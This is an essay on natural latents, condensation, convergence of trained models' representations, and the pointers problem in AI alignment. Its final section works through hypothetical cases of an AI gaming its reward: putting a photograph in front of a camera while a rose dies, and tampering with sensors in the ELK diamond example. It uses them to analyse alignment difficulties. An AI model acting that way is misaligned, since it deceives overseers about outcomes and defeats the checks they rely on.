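The exact case has a short proof. We can compute Λ′ as f₁(X₁) or as f₂(X₂). Once we know Λ, the observables are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But they are the same quantity, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if its value is certain. (If the colour could still be red or white, one copy would reveal the other.) So once we know Λ, Λ′ can have only one value.

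A natural latent is the smallest mediator, in the sense that every other mediator contains all of its information. It is also the largest redundant latent. Two natural latents over the same observables must therefore contain exactly the same information, though the agents may label it differently. So the theorem gives no reason to prefer "green" over "grue" when the two vocabularies carry the same information.

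Wentworth and Lorell think these results help explain why different minds might converge on the same concepts. An agent that can pass only a little information from one observation to its prediction of another would benefit from using the smallest mediator, and an agent that can't rely on any single observation would benefit from tracking what is redundant. They expect this of such agents but don't prove it.

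### Why only a natural latent will do

Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and both their latents mediate. By Theorem 2, Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses, if and only if her latent is natural.

The "if" half follows from Theorem 1, because Bob's latent mediates and Alice's is redundant. For the "only if" half, Alice's guarantee has to cover every mediator that Bob might use. X₁ is itself a mediator, since someone who knows X₁ has nothing more to learn about it from X₂, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₁. Bob might also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ as well. Because each observable determines her latent, it is redundant. We also assumed that it mediates, so it is natural.

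The choice of X₁ as Bob's latent also shows how weak the guarantee can be. If Bob uses X₁, he has only memorised the first photograph. Alice's colour is a function of his latent, because somebody could compute it from the pixels, but few people would say that he has a concept of colour. The theorem guarantees that the information is in Bob's latent, but not that he keeps it in a separate place or that anyone could extract it in a reasonable time.

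An unnatural latent may still translate by luck. If Alice and Bob both used (C, A), each latent would determine the other, but Alice couldn't have known this before finding out which latent Bob used.

### When the conditions hold only roughly

Real observables rarely meet either condition exactly, so the paper measures how far they fall short, in bits. The mediation error ε_med is the information that the observables still share once we know Λ. The redundancy errors, ε₁ and ε₂, are the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains when we know only X₁ or only X₂. For two observables, Theorem 1 becomes

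H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + ε₁ + ε₂

so small errors lead to a small loss in translation. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* proves the theorem independently in a few lines of algebra. It adds that nearly the same proof works if we replace entropy with the length of the shortest description of a particular piece of data. This could help anyone who doubts that it makes sense to assign joint probabilities to the latents of two different agents.

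Now suppose the photographs show only colour, each petal is equally likely to be red or white, and the two petals match 90% of the time. If Alice uses X₁ as her latent, it mediates exactly, but its redundancy error, H(X₁ | X₂), is 0.469 bits, the same uncertainty that remained when Ben misheard one coin flip in ten. If Bob uses X₂ as his latent, it leaves almost half a bit of Alice's one-bit concept undetermined.

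No other latent would be exactly natural here. All four combinations of colours can occur, so the only thing that each petal always determines on its own is a constant, and a constant doesn't explain the 0.531 bits that the petals share. Alice could instead suppose that the rose has a hidden colour, which each petal fails to match about 5.3% of the time. This hidden colour mediates exactly and has a redundancy error of about 0.30 bits for each petal. The theorem therefore guarantees a translation only to within 0.60 bits, which is poor for a one-bit concept.

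Wentworth and Lorell show more generally that an exact natural latent exists only if some feature is always the same in both observables and the observables are independent once we know that feature. They accept that many sets of observables have no natural latent, even approximately.

The paper's worked example is about a coin. Carol thinks that every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and records the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The first batch determines its own median exactly, and the second batch determines the first batch's median to within 0.058 bits on average. Most of this uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which make up roughly 6% of the possibilities. The paper counts the redundancy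 error twice and concludes that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. Tracking the two redundancy errors separately gives a bound of 0.058 bits, because one of them is zero.

This example illustrates Theorem 1, but the median is not a natural latent. If the first batch has 900 heads, the second will probably have about 900 too, and the median doesn't explain this. The bias is a better candidate, and Wentworth and Lorell give the bias of a die as an intuitive example of a natural latent, though without calculating its errors. But a finite number of rolls or flips can't determine a bias exactly, so we would have to round it. If we round coarsely, the batches still have more in common than the rounded value explains, and if we round finely, they often give different values. More flips allow finer rounding, but the same trade-off remains on a smaller scale.

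Wentworth and Lorell also expect an approximate natural latent between a system's earlier and later states whenever one part of the state lasts while everything else gets scrambled. Their example is the geometry of a rigid teacup. The layout of a flower's cells would similarly be an approximate natural latent from one day to the next. But in both cases, we would first have to know which particles belong to the object.

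### What the agents must already share

Alice and Bob have to agree on how to divide what they see into X₁ and X₂. In the example with dew, they put everything about the first petal in one observable and everything about the second petal in the other. They could instead put both petals' colours in Y₁ and both petals' dew in Y₂. The data would be the same, but Y₁ and Y₂ are independent, so they share nothing for a latent to explain. The colour is no longer a natural latent, because Y₂ doesn't reveal it. An agent who groups the data by petal and one who groups it by property could thus find different natural latents even if they agree on all the facts.

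*Natural Abstractions*, the 2023 critique by Chan, Lang and Jenner, had already objected that Wentworth's definitions depend on the choice of variables. Wentworth replied that physics strongly favours some choices because things mostly affect their immediate surroundings, so it would be strange to use a variable that mixes the states of five distant patches of space. One of the critics answered that physicists do something like this when they describe a cloud of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from it. Locality is a good reason to group the data by petal, but it doesn't show that every capable agent would do so.

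The observables also have to be large enough. A commenter pointed out that no single atom shows that it belongs to a dog, since the same atom in the same state could be in a cat. So "this is a dog" is not redundant across atoms, nor is "this is a flower" across molecules. Wentworth and Lorell's side agreed that full redundancy is the wrong condition for most everyday concepts. Requiring only that we can still recover the concept after removing any one atom is too weak, because people can recognise a dog from far fewer atoms. An intermediate condition might be that most random samples of 2% of the atoms are enough to recover the concept. The simplest version of this fails, because one can construct variables for which any 2% sample gives the answer but smaller samples give no information about it.

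Alice and Bob's predictions also have to agree very closely, as an example in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) shows. Suppose someone sends a million random bits through a channel. Alice expects the channel to deliver an exact copy, except for a 1 in 2⁵⁰ chance that it delivers unrelated random bits. Bob expects it always to deliver unrelated bits. For Alice, the whole message is a natural latent to within about a billionth of a bit. For Bob, an empty latent is natural, because the input and output have nothing in common. Their natural latents therefore differ by a million bits, though only 50 bits of evidence separate their predictions.

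One commenter doubted that this was a flaw, since a single decisive experiment can rightly change how we divide up a subject. That seems reasonable, but it means that two people who disagree about one experiment could have no guarantee that their concepts translate. *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* (2024) partly remedies this for models that combine several others. If a latent remains approximately natural however we weight the component models, it is approximately natural in each of them. The post's example is a forecast of share prices that averages several models. If one of them is an intern's model that outputs random numbers, no latent that captures the general state of the market will meet this condition.

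Even when Alice and Bob meet every condition, the theorem relates their models to each other, not to the garden. If both mistake a silk rose for a living one, their latents for "living rose" may still translate perfectly. The theorem also doesn't produce the translation. Wentworth and Lorell say that agents who want to communicate should use words for natural latents, but would still have to do "the hard work" of finding out which words stand for which latents.

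### The criticism of 2023

Chan, Lang and Jenner distinguished the claim that many minds learn similar abstractions from the claim that redundant information is the right mathematical description of those abstractions. They thought people sometimes confused the two, and they found gaps in the support for both. The theorems were about infinite limits, while people form concepts from finite data. The theorems also did not cover how a mind encodes an abstraction. Wentworth regarded the project as mainly empirical, but nearly two years after he had announced it, there had been no major experiments.

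Wentworth agreed with much of this. He said that finite cases and encoding had become his main work, and that he had been "a bit overexcited" when he made one of the unsupported claims. He had run some simple checks on networks that recognise handwritten digits. He defended his informal style, arguing that it is a mistake to formalise an idea before finding the right form for it, and that he was trying to find the truth quickly rather than produce proofs that were easy to defend.

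Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, was harsher. He shared Wentworth's hope of finding a mathematical account of concepts such as "window" and "tree", and had pursued it himself. But after many hours of questioning Wentworth, he thought the results were oversold. One theorem about redundant information worked only for infinitely many variables, and Soares could not get any result from it for a finite number. He objected that "there are only finitely many windows!" Soares thought Wentworth was doing the reverse of physicists, who often use formulas that work well in finite cases but break down at infinity. Wentworth later conceded that he had underestimated how hard it would be to extend the results to finite cases.

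Soares also worried that it might be circular to define "window" as whatever we could learn from the other windows about one we had forgotten. Such circularity isn't always a problem. Clustering programs define each group by its members and the members by their group, and they find solutions that fit both definitions. But someone still has to choose which measurements the program receives, much as Alice and Bob have to choose their observables.

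The 2025 paper answers the complaint about infinite limits well. Its theorems apply to as few as two observables and include error bounds, and the proofs are complete. It makes less progress on encoding, because it shows that two natural latents over the same observables contain the same information, but not how either mind stores it. It takes the choice of variables as given and reports no new experiments. It also establishes neither of the two claims the critics separated, because it shows only what follows if an agent's latent is natural.

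Soares expected a great many natural abstractions to exist, and thought that which ones a mind uses would depend heavily on its design, training and goals. The theorems are compatible with this, because different parts of the world have different natural latents and nothing in the paper determines which parts an agent will attend to.

### A theorem that failed

In October 2025, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed that a related result from the same summer was false. In *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell had claimed that if a roughly redundant latent is replaced with a random guess at its value based on X₁ alone, the new latent will be almost as redundant as the old one.

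Lorell published a repaired version at the end of that month. The original measured errors with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. The new version uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. With this measure, the new latent's mediation and redundancy errors are each at most five times the sum of the old latent's errors. Lorell was unsure whether this was the right measure. The mistake doesn't affect Theorems 1 and 2, whose proofs don't involve resampling.

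### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation*, also from 2025, is about how an agent should organise what it knows. Abram Demski's *Condensation* (2025) explains the theory using the example of an information desk. The clerks keep their information in notebooks, each with tags that show which questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks one or more questions, a clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to keep the total amount of text fetched low for every set of questions.

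This rewards the clerks for putting shared information in its own notebook. For example, fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, so a notebook on differential equations should have the tags of both. Ordinary compression doesn't reward this, because it only has to make the whole file short, and the result is usually unreadable until someone unpacks all of it. Demski (2026), in *Condensation and relevance*, says that condensation sorts information into "discrete droplets", so that a small part of the information is enough to answer a typical question.

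For the two photographs of petals, any arrangement needs at least as many bits as the entropy of the answers, which is 2 bits for either photograph alone and 3 bits for both together.

| Arrangement of the notebooks | Cost for X₁ | Cost for X₂ | Cost for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour in a shared notebook, each petal's dew in its own | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Colour and the first petal's dew shared, the second petal's dew separate | 2 | 3 | 3 |
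| A complete notebook for each photograph | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Everything in one notebook | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the first arrangement has the lowest possible value in every column, which makes it a *perfect* condensation. Its shared notebook contains Alice's natural latent. The second arrangement shares Bob's latent, and a clerk who wants only the second photograph has to carry a useless bit about the first petal's dew.

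Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of condensation*, prove that anyone who has a natural latent can build a condensation by putting the latent in the notebook with all the tags. The theorem that two natural latents contain the same information is then a special case of Eisenstat's theorem about condensations. So the two theories match because condensation is the more general one.

Condensation adds structure at several levels. Gillen and Chiang use 36 points in a plane that form four clusters, arranged in two groups. A good condensation has a latent for each cluster's centre, a latent for each group's centre, and one for the shape that all the clusters share. In the garden, the petals of a flower might share one notebook, and all the flowers on a bush might share another that contains their genome. A single natural latent over all the petals would leave out whatever is specific to one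 flower.

Eisenstat's theorem compares two perfect condensations of the same variables. Any latent in one, together with all the more widely shared latents above it, determines the corresponding combination in the other, and vice versa. Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary condensation*, summarises this as meaning, roughly, that there is "a right answer" to which concepts are in the data.

Demski reports that Eisenstat is wary of this way of putting it. Eisenstat thinks Wentworth's theory is too objective and wants an *intersubjective* account, in which agents have much in common but there is no universally correct way to represent the world. Demski adds that the mathematics nevertheless gives conditions under which one set of latents is correct. Those conditions are relative to a choice of variables, which Eisenstat avoids calling "observables" because dividing observations into variables already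 imposes a set of concepts on them. Condensation therefore shares the most important assumption of Wentworth and Lorell's theorems.

It also shares the problem of existence. For the two petals that match 90% of the time, a perfect condensation could put only a constant in the shared notebook, for the reason given earlier. The clerk would then need a full notebook for each petal, which takes 2 bits when the minimum is 1.469, so no perfect condensation exists. Demski notes that some data have no condensation that is even close to perfect. He also points out that the theory does not count the computation clerks need to follow their instructions, and that its rules about tags are artificial.

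In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) works on conditions that more kinds of data would meet. One difficulty is that objects of similar size interfere with one another. In a picture of a tree, one latent might describe the tree's overall position and another the shape of a branch. If the tree is much larger than the branch, we can work out the tree's position without looking at the branch, and the two latents remain separate. If the branch makes up much of the tree, information about either latent is partly information about the other. A flower and its stem would probably raise the same difficulty.

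In such cases, two agents' concepts may not match one-to-one. Eisenstat's example is a random walk, a path that moves up or down by one step at random. One agent summarises the walk by its position at the halfway point, then at points roughly a quarter and three-quarters of the way along, and so on. Another agent does the same but uses slightly different points. None of the first agent's variables has an exact counterpart among the second's, but a few of the second's together almost determine each of the first's. Eisenstat doesn't yet know whether this is the best possible result for the random walk, or how far it extends to other systems.

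## How far the concepts of trained models agree

The theorems about natural latents and condensation give conditions under which two agents' concepts must correspond, but they don't show whether any real agents meet those conditions. Researchers can partly check this in trained AI models, because they can read every number that a model computes. Two models trained on text are usually fairly similar inside. A model trained on text and one trained on pictures have matching broad categories, but their finer details match much less.

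### Counting shared neighbours

A model represents each word or picture it receives as a *vector*, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. To compare two models, researchers look at how the vectors within each model relate to one another. If "rose" is close to "tulip" and far from "gravel" in both, the models agree to that extent. Comparing the two models' vectors number by number wouldn't work, because the tenth number in one has no particular connection with the tenth in the other, and the lists may differ in length.

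Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, describe these relations with a *kernel*:

K(x, y) = ⟨f(x), f(y)⟩

Here f(x) is the vector for input x, and the angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is large when two long vectors point in nearly the same direction. Rotating all of a model's vectors together leaves the kernel unchanged.

The measure of agreement between two models counts the nearest neighbours that a word has in both. Suppose the ten nearest neighbours of "rose" in one model are tulip, peony, lily, daisy, carnation, petal, thorn, bouquet, hedge and garden. In another model they are tulip, peony, lily, daisy, carnation, pink, red, wine, perfume and valentine. The lists share five of their ten words, so the score for "rose" is 0.5. The models' overall score is the average over all the words in the test. Identical neighbour lists give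 a score of 1. In a test of 1,024 words, two unrelated models would score about 0.01 by chance, because each list contains 10 of the 1,023 other words.

To compare a vision model with a language model, researchers need pictures with captions. They use the vision model to find the ten pictures nearest to a photograph of a rose, and the language model to find the ten captions nearest to that photograph's caption. Then they count how many of those captions belong to those ten pictures.

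Other measures compare the whole layout. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares all the pairwise similarities in one model with those in the other. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) ranks all the pairwise distances in each model and measures how well the rankings agree.

### The platonic claim

Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality", whatever kind of data they learn from. They named the hypothesis after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things, and they likened pictures and text to those shadows.

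Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models with different designs, training methods and data. They grouped the models by how many of a standard set of visual tasks each could do well, and found that models in the more capable groups had more similar internal representations. In another test, they used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and found that the better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbours it shared with the vision models. The highest score was 0.16, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. They left open whether the gap between this score and full agreement is noise or a real difference.

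They suggest that models converge because fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, because larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and because training favours simple solutions. They also prove that convergence would happen in an idealised world, where each event has exactly one picture and exactly one sentence. The proof concerns models that learn which observations tend to occur together. With enough data, the kernel of such a model becomes, up to a constant,

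K(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

which measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. If roses appear in 1% of scenes, bees in 2%, and both in 0.2%, they occur together ten times as often as chance would predict. In the idealised world, this ratio is the same whether we count pictures or sentences, so both models end up with the same kernel. Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, and Huh and colleagues accept that this limits how far the models can agree.

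### Correcting the measures

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons, unrelated to what models have learned, why larger models can get higher similarity scores. Longer vectors raise CKA even when the numbers in them are random. Also, researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so a model with more layers has more chances of a lucky match.

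To correct the score, they shuffle the captions, so that the photograph of the rose might get the caption of a bridge, and compute the best match again. After many shuffles, they set the new zero at a level that shuffled data exceed at most 5% of the time. If the original score was 0.5 and this level was 0.4, the corrected score is (0.5 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.17.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 pictures with captions. The correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models increasingly agree about which things are close together, but not about how close. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports a similar result, also for 204 pairs. The more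 closely its measure requires the actual similarity values to agree, the lower the corrected scores and the weaker the trend with model size.

The measured agreement also depends on the number of pictures. With only 1,024 to choose from, two models may both pick another red flower as the nearest neighbour of a rose because the set contains nothing closer. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the comparison with up to 15 million pictures and captions. The overlap among ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, or from more than one shared neighbour per picture to about one for every twelve pictures. This is still far above chance. Pairs of models that both used text, or both used pictures, kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so having more items does not by itself explain the drop. In the paper's illustration, the vision model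 finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car.

When Koepke and colleagues instead counted the nearest 1% of items as neighbours, agreement between vision and language models stayed stable as the collection grew. They also tested whether better descriptions would close the gap, using captions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled dataset. Agreement stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. Measured by RSA, it reached only 51–58% of the agreement between two vision models.

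They also found that recent language models no longer followed the upward trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, think poor captions are part of the reason. With 21 language models and the original Wikipedia captions, the correlation between neighbour overlap and scores on a general-knowledge test was 0.46. It was 0.66 with detailed captions that people wrote for another set of pictures, and still 0.59 after a model cut those captions to a tenth of their length. Neighbour overlap did not correlate significantly with scores on a mathematics test.

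So the trend with ability seems real, at least for knowledge of the world. But Herbst and colleagues used 1,024 pictures at a time, so their result concerns broad categories and doesn't answer the objection about detail. Their best scores between vision and language models were above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind.

### Translation without a dictionary

All these measurements require somebody to say which caption goes with which picture. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used no matched pairs to translate between text models' *embeddings*, single vectors that stand for whole passages. Their program received one model's embeddings of a million passages and another model's embeddings of a million different passages, and learned to turn the first model's vectors into the second's.

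It did this by meeting several requirements at once. A second network should not be able to tell translated vectors from genuine ones, translating a vector there and back should return the original, and passages that were close together should stay close together. This can work for the same reason that someone can align two unlabelled maps of an island when its coastline is irregular enough that only one position fits.

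To test the program, Jha and colleagues translated the embedding of a new passage and checked whether the closest of 8,192 candidates was the right one. It was right 82–100% of the time, depending on the pair of models. Some pairs were easy because both models were based on the same older model, BERT, and their untranslated vectors already matched almost perfectly. The range was the same for models with different bases, even though their untranslated vectors did no better than guessing.

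Scores varied much more on hospital records, from 1% to 100%, and were poor for CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions, where they ranged from 0 to 72%. Training was unstable, so Jha and colleagues reported the best of several runs. Even so, the results are strong evidence that concepts can be translated between text models. The method also produces an actual translation, which the theorems about natural latents don't.

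Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried to match pictures with words by searching for the pairing that best aligns the distances between pictures in a vision model with the distances between words in a language model. They succeeded in many cases, but Koepke and colleagues point out that the tests used small sets of categories and that the results don't extend to realistic collections.

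Similar layouts might make no difference to what models do. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, therefore looked for the direction in a model's internal state that most increases its tendency to produce a given word. They compared these directions for 1,456 words in 23 language models from five families. In late layers, the average chance-corrected CKA between models from different families was 0.78. It fell to 0.002 when they shuffled the words. The models' output vocabularies alone scored 0.64, so much of the agreement is already present there.

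They then used some of the words to fit a single rotation from one model's directions to another's. In one demonstration, they took the difference between the directions for "elephant" and "dog" in a model trained only on text, and used the rotation to convert it to a direction in a model that answers questions about pictures. They had fitted the rotation without using either word. When they added the converted direction to the second model's representation of a photograph of a dog, the model output "elephant".

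The method also worked with 19 image classifiers that had never processed text, so it does not require a model trained on pictures paired with text, as the second model was. A rotation fitted on fewer than 600 class names could raise the score of a class it had not been fitted on above almost all the others. This is good evidence that the similarity affects what models do, though Murphy and Brostow still needed shared class names to fit the rotation, and people had chosen the classes.

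### Colours, people and brains

Huh and colleagues reproduced a finding by Abdou and colleagues that models trained only on text arrange colour words much as people perceive the colours, for example with orange between red and yellow. The match improves as the models get larger. Huh and colleagues also counted how often colours occur near one another in a set of small photographs, and recovered roughly the same arrangement without any text.

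They also cite experiments in which people and vision models largely agreed about which images look alike, even though nobody had trained the models to imitate human judgements. Other studies they review found similarities between trained networks and brain activity. One of these, by Conwell and colleagues, found that the training data strongly affected how well a network matched the brain.

The colour result is less surprising than it seems, because cameras record the light that human eyes can see and writers describe the colours people notice. Both the photographs and the text therefore leave out the ultraviolet that a bee sees.

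### The shared-data explanation

The same reasoning can explain much of the other agreement. People took and framed the photographs, wrote the captions and decided what to keep. The pictures and text are mostly about human-sized things that matter to people. A vision model and a language model might both place roses near tulips because people treat them as garden flowers. The models also have similar designs and a similar bias toward simple solutions. On this view, they have converged on the way people depict the world. A model trained on quantum simulations or surveys of galaxies might contain nothing like "flower". Koepke and colleagues likewise say that agreement about broad categories is "expected from overlapping internet data".

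Adding more data might not change this, because satellite images and medical scans come from instruments that people designed to record what they thought worth recording. Data from different scales might also fail to combine into one set of concepts. For example, a theory that treats light as rays predicts infinite brightness at caustics, the bright lines on the floor of a swimming pool. The real lines have fine fringes that come from light's wave nature, and physicists need special methods to describe them. But if every capable learner needed the same concepts at each scale, they would still have converged. The natural abstraction hypothesis doesn't require one set of concepts to work at every scale.

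The best answer to the shared-data explanation is that people mostly don't control what a photograph shows once they have chosen its subject. Nobody arranged for petals to grow on stems or for bees to visit flowers, and almost any record of a garden would contain these regularities. The data are therefore alike partly because of the world they record. Huh and colleagues' proof makes this more precise. In their idealised world, two models agree because both kinds of data preserve the same facts about which events occur together.

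However, the proof covers only the events that somebody recorded. Suppose photographers prefer roses with bees on them, so bees appear in half of all rose pictures though only a fifth of roses have one. A vision model trained on these photographs will place roses and bees closer together than one trained on random views of the garden. A language model will agree with the model trained on photographs if writers have the same preference. So the agreement isn't merely a human convention, but observers who sampled the world differently might not share it.

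Pictures and captions both come from people and often show the same scenes, yet vision and language models arrange the details differently. This suggests that shared data doesn't settle whether models' concepts agree. It also suggests that the kind of sense an observer has matters even when the subject is the same, as Soto argued about natural abstractions.

### An experiment that could separate them

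To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary how the data is selected and the kind of sensor that records it. They could send two cameras through the same gardens, one ordinary and one that records only ultraviolet. People would choose what to photograph for half of the training data, and a timer would take the other half of the pictures along a random route. Researchers would then train two models of the same design on each of the four resulting training sets.

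They would then test all eight models on the same few million moments, recorded by both cameras, so that the test covers detail as well as broad categories. The two models from each training set would show how much agreement to expect when models differ only by chance. If human selection explains convergence, agreement should fall below that level between models trained on pictures people chose and models trained on pictures the timer took, even when the camera is the same. If Huh and colleagues are right, agreement should approach that level across all four sets as the models improve, except where one camera records something the other can't. Comparing untrained models, as Herbst and colleagues did, would show how much similarity comes from design alone.

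Scale needs a different test. Ideally, researchers would train a model to predict the molecules in Wentworth's simulated garden, without giving it any outlines or names, and look for an internal state that follows the flower. Nobody can run that simulation, but the burning fuse that Beck and Ramstead used has only 200 points. Researchers could train a network to predict the fuel and temperature at each point, then compare its states with those of a model trained on films of flames. If both had a state for the moving flame, shared data would be hard to use as an explanation, because nobody would have marked a flame in the fuse data. One success on such a simple system would still be weak evidence about flowers.

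### What a match leaves open

Even a perfect overlap score would not show what the models' representations are about. Overlap measures compare only how the vectors within each model relate to one another, and those relations can stay the same while the referents change, as in the permutation argument. Two models, each trained in a different one of Strawson's duplicate gardens, could match perfectly even though, on a causal theory, their words would refer to different roses.

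In most of these tests, researchers know that two vectors both concern roses because they gave both models the word "rose", or because a person matched the photograph with the caption. Jha and colleagues' program doesn't need this matching, but it only connects one model's vectors with another's. It doesn't show what in the world the vectors refer to, just as two unlabelled maps may fit together perfectly without showing which island they depict.

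Overlap scores are also weak evidence of whether models agree on where an object ends. "Rose" could have the same ten neighbours in a model that counts the stem as part of the rose and in one that doesn't. To detect the difference, researchers would have to test which pixels in a photograph each model assigns to the rose.

A low score doesn't show that two representations are about different things, either. A gardener who knows roses by scent might find them similar to jasmine, while one who knows them by sight might find them similar to peonies. Both would still water the same plant if asked to water the rose by the gate.

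## Pointing a goal at a thing rather than at evidence of it

The gardener who knows roses by scent and the one who knows them by sight both want the plant by the gate to live. Neither would accept perfume or a photograph instead. It is hard to give a machine the same kind of goal because its developers can reward it only for what they can check, which is usually just evidence about the rose, such as a picture.

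### A camera above the rose

Suppose a company builds a system to look after one rose. A camera points at the flower, and a program checks the picture every day. The system gets a reward of 1 if the picture shows a living rose and 0 if it doesn't. It has a robot arm, a watering can and a printer, so it can either tend the rose or print a photograph of the rose in bloom and fix it in front of the lens.

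| What happens | Rose | Picture | Reward | What the owner wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system tends the rose | Alive | Living rose | 1 | 1 |
| The system puts up a photograph and the rose dies | Dead | Living rose | 1 | 0 |
| A leaf sticks to the lens while the rose thrives | Alive | No rose | 0 | 1 |

Training strengthens whatever earns reward, and the behaviours in the first two rows earn the same amount. In practice, training may even favour the photograph, for example if it stays up on 99 days out of 100 while a tended rose looks alive on only 95.

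Taking away the printer during training will lead the system to tend the rose, but its record will fit two goals equally well: keeping the rose alive, and making the camera show a living rose. Nobody will see the difference until someone leaves a photograph of a rose within its reach. A second camera makes cheating harder, but the reward still depends on pictures.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe a similar danger. Developers train a model to predict what cameras will show, then search for actions whose predicted pictures look good, and some of those actions tamper with the cameras. In the main example, which *Core assumptions of ELK* retells, an AI protects a diamond from theft by controlling a building full of sensors and machinery. *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* narrows this to whether there is a screen in front of the camera, which is almost exactly the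 case of the rose and the photograph.

The prediction model may well contain the answer, since a screen affects what the camera will show later. But the developers don't know which signs of a screen to look for. Extracting such facts from the model is the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK.

### Caring about things one can only infer

Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) argues that the difficulty goes beyond cameras. It treats a person as an ideal decision-maker who chooses the action a that maximises

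E[u(X) | do(a)]

Here X stands for all the variables in the person's world-model, u(X) is how good they consider a given state of them, and E is the average over what they don't know. Nearly everything u depends on is latent. For example, the gardener sees light, but she cares about a rose. She cares about the rose itself, not her estimate of it, so if a thief replaced it with a silk one, she would lose something she values even if she never noticed.

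To help her, an AI needs to know what in the world, or in its own world-model, corresponds to her latent variables. Wentworth calls this the *pointers problem*.

Sometimes nothing in the world corresponds to a person's concepts. A person may want ghosts to be happy, and if there are no ghosts, it is unclear what would satisfy that wish. Wentworth doesn't think all concepts are like this. "Tree" stands for a pattern that occurs all over the Earth and helps with prediction, so even an AI with a very different world-model could recognise it.

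People also care about things they never estimate. Suppose the gardener values a thousand roses, and u is the sum of f(Xᵢ) over all of them, where Xᵢ is the condition of rose i. If a decision affects only the third rose, she only needs to compare values of f(X₃). She may never have estimated the condition of the other 999, in which case an AI has no estimates to look up.

People also can't always tell from their observations whether they got what they wanted. Wentworth imagines paying someone to engrave our names on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system. We would care if they left the names off, but we might never find out.

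Asking people to rank outcomes doesn't avoid the problem. If an AI shows people pictures of possible worlds, they may notice a massacre only where the pictures include news reports of it. The AI could then learn that people prefer massacres that stay out of the news. People could rank the AI's proposed actions instead, but they can't foresee all the consequences. Some actions may also involve concepts missing from their world-model, just as someone in the Middle Ages could hardly have ranked plans for genetic engineering.

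Watching what people do isn't enough either. Suppose the gardener's u is 1 if the rose is alive and 0 if it is dead. We can define a second score that depends only on what she sees, o, and what she does, a:

v(o, a) = E[u(X) | o, do(a)]

v might be 0.95 if she waters the rose and then sees a healthy flower through the window, but 0.3 if she sees the same thing after taping a photograph to the window. Averaging v over what she might see gives E[u(X) | do(a)], so maximising v leads to exactly the same choices as maximising u, and we couldn't tell from her choices whether she cares about the rose or about this score.

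This also shows that the camera's reward is flawed because it gives the same score to a picture of the rose and a picture of a photograph, however they came about. Its dependence on evidence is not the flaw, since v depends on evidence too. To use v instead, developers would need the gardener's whole world-model, including her estimate of the chance that a rose behind a photograph is still alive, and they would inherit all her mistakes.

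### Demski's distinctions

Abram Demski's follow-up, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), separates several difficulties that people had conflated when discussing Wentworth's post. These difficulties matter because of Goodhart's law, which here means that if a goal is only roughly right, it is rarely good enough once a system pursues it hard.

People can't evaluate options well, so even a perfect model of human judgement would lead an AI to options that look good to people but may not be good. Nobody can write out human values in full either, so developers have to give a system a little information that directs it to learn the rest.

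The evidence an agent learns from may also fit too many answers. Stuart Armstrong showed that a person's behaviour is compatible with very different combinations of values, beliefs and irrationality, and that preferring simple explanations doesn't help. An agent could easily infer the exact opposite of the person's real values and assume that the person always acts against those inferred values.

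Demski thinks Wentworth was mainly concerned with *ontology mismatch*, in which the AI's world-model lacks the variables that people's values are about. For example, people talk about depression as one hidden condition, but many psychologists think it is a group of symptoms that reinforce one another. An AI might model all the symptoms in detail yet have no variable for depression. It shouldn't respond by convincing people that depression has been cured, and it would do poor work if it replaced its better model with theirs.

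Demski suggests that people should judge, by their own standards, whether the AI's estimates track the truth. According to their own beliefs about the world, the AI's estimate should correlate with the real value of the latent variable, not with their estimate of it. For example, a gardener may trust a plant pathologist who tells her that a healthy-looking rose has a virus. She doesn't need to understand the test, but she needs a reason to think that a positive result indicates the virus. An AI that aimed only to agree with her would call the rose healthy.

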